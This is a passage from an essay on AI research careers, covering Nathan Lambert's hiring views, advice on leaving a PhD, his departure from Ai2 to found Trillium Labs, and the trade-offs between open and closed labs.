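Two of Lambert's recent hires at Ai2 show how these signals work together. Neither came through applications on the careers page. Lambert knew of Finbarr Timbers through Timbers's blog and online reputation. Tyler, whose surname Lambert doesn't give, sent an excellent cold email with high-quality blog posts on subjects Lambert was working on at the time, and had also made meaningful contributions to open-source language-model software. The email got Lambert's attention, and he could judge Tyler's work from the posts and code.

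The pattern was similar in 2025. Lambert told ChinaTalk that his team's last three engineering hires were people he had long known or wanted to hire, or strangers who wrote to him with work he could easily look at. He had also read hundreds of CVs and found many of them lukewarm. He expects most people to take longer to find a first real collaborator than the year it took him at Berkeley. He compared the effort of becoming visible to qualifying for the Boston Marathon, which he thinks most people could do if they were willing to train seven to ten hours a week for 48 weeks.

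### Can an employer trust "vibes"?

Lambert's best advice to other employers on finding obsessed people is "vibes", and he asks readers for something better. In a footnote he adds that some companies recruit heavily from Twitter, and others from GPU Mode, a community for people who program graphics processors, or from contests to train a small language model as fast as possible. All of these favour people who are already visible. Lambert can say that Timbers and Tyler turned out well, but he can't know how the quieter applicants would have done. The few replies to the essay on Interconnects were all approving, and none raised this problem.

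Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts much less weight on being known. In 2022 he applied to several safety organisations, reached the final stages at more than one and received no offers. By the time he wrote *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he had conducted 70 to 100 interviews in a year as an employer. His main advice is to get good at the work and provide evidence that others can check. He thinks a network helps a bit but can't make up for missing skills.

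Hobbhahn compares two imaginary candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Both have a decent background and interesting ideas, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. Three months is very little compared with the five or so years of education both candidates have, but the project makes a huge difference to the employer, who can now see the candidate's skill and knows that they finish things.

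Lambert would pick the same candidate. The two men agree about public work, and Hobbhahn says that organisations that approached him almost always mentioned one of his blog posts. They differ on the next step, where Hobbhahn trusts structured interviews because he thinks nobody can pass for a good machine-learning engineer for an hour without being one. He calls the system fairly meritocratic, partly because he came to agree with his own rejections. But employers seldom learn whether a rejection was a mistake, and Hobbhahn shares this blind spot with Lambert.

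The best evidence on this point is a comment that Neel Nanda, who selects trainees for the MATS research programme, left under Hobbhahn's post. Nanda has seen both his applicants' CVs and their results on a ten-hour task. He calls CV screening very noisy and says he learns far more from the task. He accepts many people who look mediocre on paper and turns down others who look good. A test like that takes an applicant a day or so, but it doesn't require followers or a $4,000 computer. Lambert could also use one to find the people he overlooks when he relies on instinct, if his team could spare the time to mark it.

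### When to leave a PhD

People regularly ask Lambert whether they should leave a doctorate for a job. His rule on Interconnects is that students have little reason to stay if they don't want to become professors and have an offer to do modelling research, meaning work on the models themselves, at a frontier lab. He finds that people often stay out of pride in finishing something hard, which he respects. The rule doesn't apply to students without such an offer, and most will never have one. Lambert thinks academia is probably the more nurturing place for them, though they give up a lot of income by staying.

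Suppose Hanna, a third-year student, wants to work in industry and has an offer to work on reinforcement learning for Gemini. She meets both conditions of Lambert's rule, so he would tell her to leave her degree and take the job. She should still find out which team she would join, because a career at a closed lab depends on responsibility and good execution, and Lambert says that being in the core group matters. She should also meet her future colleagues, since he advises choosing jobs for the people, advice he admits is hard to reconcile with the rule. If she were six months from finishing and Google would wait, she would lose little by completing the degree, though Lambert's rule makes no exception for this.

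Owen also wants a career in industry, but he fails the second condition because his offer is a product job, building features for ChatGPT. Lambert warns that people who take product work at a frontier lab instead of a PhD can get absorbed into "the corporate machine" and end up on the standard tech career ladder. For someone who wants to be known for research, that is a good reason to stay and try again for a modelling job. But if Owen likes building products or needs the money, the standard ladder is a good outcome. Lambert judges the job by how much it helps a person stand out, which matters more to him than to most people.

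Ruth has an offer to do modelling research at Anthropic, but she wants to be a professor. She doesn't meet the first condition, so the rule gives her no reason to leave her doctorate. Universities normally expect a doctorate and judge candidates largely on published work, and a closed lab might not let her publish. It would be hard to turn down the money for a career in which jobs are scarce, so she would do well to ask whether Anthropic would take her as a summer intern instead. Lambert can't draw on his own experience here, because he finished his doctorate and never had to make this choice.

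## Open lab or closed lab: leaving Ai2 in 2026

Lambert left Ai2 four months after advertising two jobs on his team there. Timbers, whom he had recruited, left later the same month. Lambert advises choosing a job for the people, but anyone who had taken one of these jobs for that reason would soon have had different colleagues.

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, had already stepped down after two and a half years, and the chief operating officer was leaving too. The board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale of AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said this was "really hard" inside a nonprofit, and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donations. Ai2 would continue Olmo, and it still had a five-year, $152 million programme, backed by the US National Science Foundation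 and Nvidia, to build open models for science.

In *Farewell Ai2*, on Interconnects, Lambert says he left because he needed a new start and fresh perspectives. He doesn't give the change of leadership as a reason. After Olmo 3 came out in November 2025, he could see changes coming, and he never got another big post-training project going. He also thought fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind the frontier as they had ever been, and were falling further behind. He wanted to fix that, but wasn't sure he would manage it in 2026.

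He came very close to taking an industry job. He told Interconnects readers that June that he had searched widely but found few companies excited about him continuing to write. Freedom to write had also been one of his conditions when he chose Ai2 in 2023. He considered running the newsletter full time, but decided that commentary alone wouldn't build the open research community he wanted. He also admits that he doesn't do well with a boss, which is a reason to start any organisation, open or closed.

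On 2 October Lambert and his co-founder, Tom Zick, launched Trillium Labs. The announcement, listed on Interconnects, describes its purpose as "fostering the open science of frontier AI". Few readers could do the same, because a research nonprofit needs donors who already trust its founder. Lambert could point to Ai2's models and his tens of thousands of subscribers. His reasons for working in the open apply more widely than his decision to found a lab.

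### What working in public does for a career

Lambert thinks he and others at Ai2 did well because they combined responsibility, execution and public visibility. Someone who runs the mathematics part of a model's post-training has responsibility if the model's mathematics depends on them, execution if they do the work well and on time, and visibility if outsiders know who did it. Lambert wrote in the hiring essay on Interconnects that visibility is almost always impossible at a closed lab. A researcher there has to rely on responsibility and execution, so they need to be in the core group, and excellent work on a model that nobody uses won't help.

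Lambert says people often overestimate the technical ability of someone who works in public. This means that part of the reward is for being seen. Closed labs also hire from one another all the time, so their recruiters can evidently find good people the public has never heard of. Losing visibility probably matters most to someone who wants a readership or an organisation of their own, as Lambert has, and much less to someone whose next employer will be another frontier lab.

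A company job can still allow a researcher to publish. *A note from the lab*, from Baseten's research group, Base Labs, promises to "publish without exception". If the AI infrastructure company keeps that promise, a researcher there could build a public record. An applicant would be wise to check what such a group has published recently and ask who can block a paper.

Lambert also claims that the largest returns go to people who build something distinctive, "at least in reputation". He argues that many capable people are heading for the same few labs, where it is hard to stand out, while someone doing good work elsewhere has less competition. He says his own rise owed much to senior scientists leaving public view, which was still happening in 2026. Lambert set out these views when he heard that Andrej Karpathy, one of the best-known teachers of AI, was joining Anthropic.

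Open research may still have room for a few newcomers, but if hundreds of researchers took Lambert's advice, open work would no longer set them apart. Lambert himself promises great returns only to "some" of those who choose open work over a closed lab, and he is addressing people with a safety net. That choice is risky for a graduate with debts, and Lambert's own rule on leaving a PhD favours the frontier labs.

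### What it does for everyone else

Lambert's remaining arguments concern the public, and they could hold even if open work hurt researchers' careers. He argues that academic researchers long worked at the cutting edge of new technologies and could explain them to everyone else as neutral experts. AI research is now becoming closed, and an industry that has earned the public's distrust is telling people to expect enormous changes. Lambert thinks policymakers and teachers need someone else to ask. He also expects that China could become the global home of AI research within a few years, because research concentrates where ideas are accessible and spread quickly.

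Konwinski (2026) reaches a similar view in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, which discusses a dispute over Anthropic. The company had changed how a model behaved without telling users, and it reversed course after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the people running frontier labs are mostly thoughtful, but that a company in control of the frontier starts to assume it has the right to make such decisions. An outside scientist can at least notice and complain. Lambert isn't completely neutral, since he has paid agreements with two AI companies, but he doesn't need a frontier lab's permission to criticise its model.

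Open work also saves other researchers effort. Lambert regards Ai2's best work as research infrastructure. Students elsewhere can vary a published recipe, and together they can answer far more questions than Ai2 could. At one leading university he met many who were building on Olmo. Ai2's *OMAI compute now live* adds that closed labs spend much of their computing on experiments no outsider sees, so other labs have to pay to repeat them. Ai2 was promoting its own publicly funded computing here, but the point about duplicated experiments is hard to dispute.

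It is less clear how much outsiders can do with a published recipe. Companies and nonprofits ask Lambert to advise on post-training, but he said on the Interconnects podcast with Timbers that he can't really do it without spending 20 hours a week on the details of their recipe. He added that even a fully documented recipe is hard to modify and study.

Openness can also do harm. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released the weights of Claude Mythos, a model widely feared as a hacking tool, in April 2026. In late October, after a rush of critical software vulnerabilities that month, he largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it, was no expert on cybersecurity, and might have been wrong to use the word "fine". The danger comes from releasing very capable models, so it matters little to a student who publishes an experiment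 on a small one, but someone who joins an open lab hoping to catch up with the frontier ought to have an opinion about it.

A researcher could agree with all of Lambert's public arguments and still take a job at a closed lab, because the public gets most of the benefit of open work while the researcher gives up the closed lab's pay. Lambert says he doesn't fault anyone for this, and instead blames a system in which scientists can't easily get support for bold work in the public interest.

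### Pay, computing and interesting work

Timbers gave a good reason for choosing a closed lab in the same podcast, on his last day at Ai2. In his experience, the places that pay the most are often also doing the most interesting work, because frontier labs have the resources for it, so people who join them can learn a lot as well as earn well.

Timbers doesn't think high pay alone is enough reason to take a job. Around 2021 he was at DeepMind, which paid much less than cryptocurrency companies did, and he believes leaving for one of them would have been a mistake. Some well-paid AI work doesn't appeal to him either, such as ordering data from a vendor, training a model on it and reporting whether the model improved. That work may help the product, but he doubts the researcher will learn much from it. Ai2 and Marin, a project that develops its models in public, can't afford to buy progress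 this way, so they have to make it through science. He thinks that can be better for a long career.

Farhadi's reason was that some questions can only be studied on very large models, which only companies can pay for. Lambert accepts that some research needs vast computing power and that it will directly shape the most important tools of the day. In the podcast, he also concedes that researchers who get computing power are far more likely to succeed, which he calls "a horrible equilibrium for the world, but kind of realistically true". This weakens his argument about careers, since visibility isn't worth much to researchers who can't run experiments that interest others.

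Closed labs may also have better colleagues. In November Lambert quoted Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, who said that American open-model efforts lack talent more than money because most of the best people work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Lambert agreed completely and concluded that the open side needs leaders who can attract such people. A new PhD who wants to learn from the best could just as reasonably decide to apply to Anthropic.

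A job at an open lab can also be insecure. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* describes nonprofit labs as caught between increasingly wary donors and the temptation to become companies. Corporate support can also disappear. After Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, Lambert expected the company's lavish funding of open models to end.

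Lambert worries about how closed labs use junior people. On visits to the San Francisco Bay Area, he meets very junior researchers who dread the money and opportunities they might be missing. Yet he seldom hears juniors at the established labs, or at the richly funded new ones, say they are doing the most important work there. If his impression is right, many of them give up visibility without getting much responsibility in return. His sample is poor, though, because the people closest to a lab's secrets are the least free to describe their work to a newsletter writer. An applicant can find out more by asking what the last junior hire was in charge of after a year.

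Timbers, who calls his own career fairly opportunistic, still thinks people with a strong conviction should follow it. He cited a University of Alberta group that worked on computer poker until it was one of the two leading groups in the field, and DeepMind then hired its members together. He also cited Ai2 researchers who started working on language before large language models existed, stayed for almost a decade, and had strong opportunities when they left. Both groups picked fields that came to matter, and equally devoted people in other fields are harder to remember. The poker researchers also moved to a company, so a few years of open work needn't rule out a closed lab later.

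Lambert agrees about conviction, but admits that this is easy for him to say now that he is established.

### What open researchers can still do

Lambert discussed the shortage of computing power in his Cornell talk on 20 November 2026. He showed SemiAnalysis estimates in which post-training's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing rises to 55 percent, while the share of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, falls from 67 percent to 7. Lambert compares post-training now to pretraining at the start of 2023, when complete runs were becoming too expensive for most groups. He thinks a lot of funding and commitment can solve the problem.

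Much of the new cost comes from longer tasks. The slides include figures from one day of training at Microsoft AI, which Lambert doesn't count as a frontier developer. Its model took a median of 2 minutes on an instruction-following task, but 93 minutes and 249 turns on a software-engineering task. Labs also pay for other models to grade answers that no program can check.

Lambert's other main point was more hopeful. The open literature has a lot of empty space around ideas that he expects to matter in five or more years, and it has been like this for a long time. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, lists six questions that he considers vastly underexplored:

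- **Harness design.** How should researchers design the software around a model, which manages the information it sees, so that people can use models in new ways?
- **Character training.** How do developers give a model its personality, and how does that affect safety, trust and the spread of the technology?
- **Open-source reinforcement-learning environments.** How can researchers create training tasks openly and in large numbers?
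- **Reasoning efficiency.** How can they control how much reasoning a model needs to reach an answer?
- **Scaling laws for reinforcement learning.** What is a principled way to run experiments for large-scale post-training?
- **Multi-agent scaling laws.** What are the main things to study when many models work together?

Of these, character training and reasoning efficiency look the most affordable for a small group, since even a small model has a personality of sorts and can use more words than it needs. Scaling laws look the hardest, because finding one requires training models at many sizes, and the largest runs test whether it holds.

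Lambert's record is as useful as his list for choosing among projects. He says in *Farewell Ai2* that he was ruthless about refusing work that didn't matter and that he made everything he finished public. None of his medium-sized projects of the past few years failed, which makes him wonder whether he took enough risk. He ended the Cornell talk by considering which of his own projects AI could nearly automate and which scientific work lasts. A student could ask the same two questions about a project before starting it.

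The third item on the list shows what a small group can do. A reinforcement-learning environment consists of tasks, the tools a model may use on them, and a way to score the result. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that very little high-quality data of this kind is public, and that other new labs buy theirs from brokers. Feuer works on Marin, which published everything needed to reproduce its Snowball model, but Marin estimates that Snowball is still nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

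One way around the shortage is to generate the environments. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from 1 December 2026, presents an agent with only 4 billion parameters that researches questions by searching for information. Ai2 trained it entirely in simulated search environments that software built automatically. Ai2 owns these environments and doesn't depend on a commercial search engine whose results change from day to day.

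Suppose three doctoral students with one eight-processor machine want to know whether variety matters in such training. They generate 2,000 search tasks about medicine and 2,000 more across ten subjects. They train one copy of a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model on each set, with the same number of updates, then test both on subjects that neither has seen. They run each version three times because reinforcement learning results vary somewhat between runs. They also read a hundred answers themselves to check whether the grading model has been rewarding confident but wrong answers. If the models trained on the varied set score higher by clearly more than the difference between repeated runs, variety helps a model of this size.

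Time would be their main problem. Web-research attempts at Microsoft AI took a median of 51 minutes. If the students' attempts took as long, and they waited for a full batch before each update, 200 updates would take at least a week and all six runs at least six weeks. They would do better to design shorter searches. They could also pay for a service such as Tinker, which runs the training on its own machines. Timbers thinks this makes more sense for academics than renting processors they can't keep in use.

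The students could not find out whether variety still helps a frontier model. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on the same day as DR Tulu 2, has about a trillion parameters, 250 times as many as theirs. They could train models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters to see whether the advantage shrinks with size, but they would still have to extrapolate from 4 billion parameters to a trillion. They also could not compare their tasks with the private ones that companies buy, or study work that takes an agent several days. A closed lab might have run the same experiment a year earlier without publishing the result.

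They could still publish the tasks, the code and all six models under their own names. Ai2 or Marin could then repeat the comparison on a larger model if someone there thought it was worth the compute.
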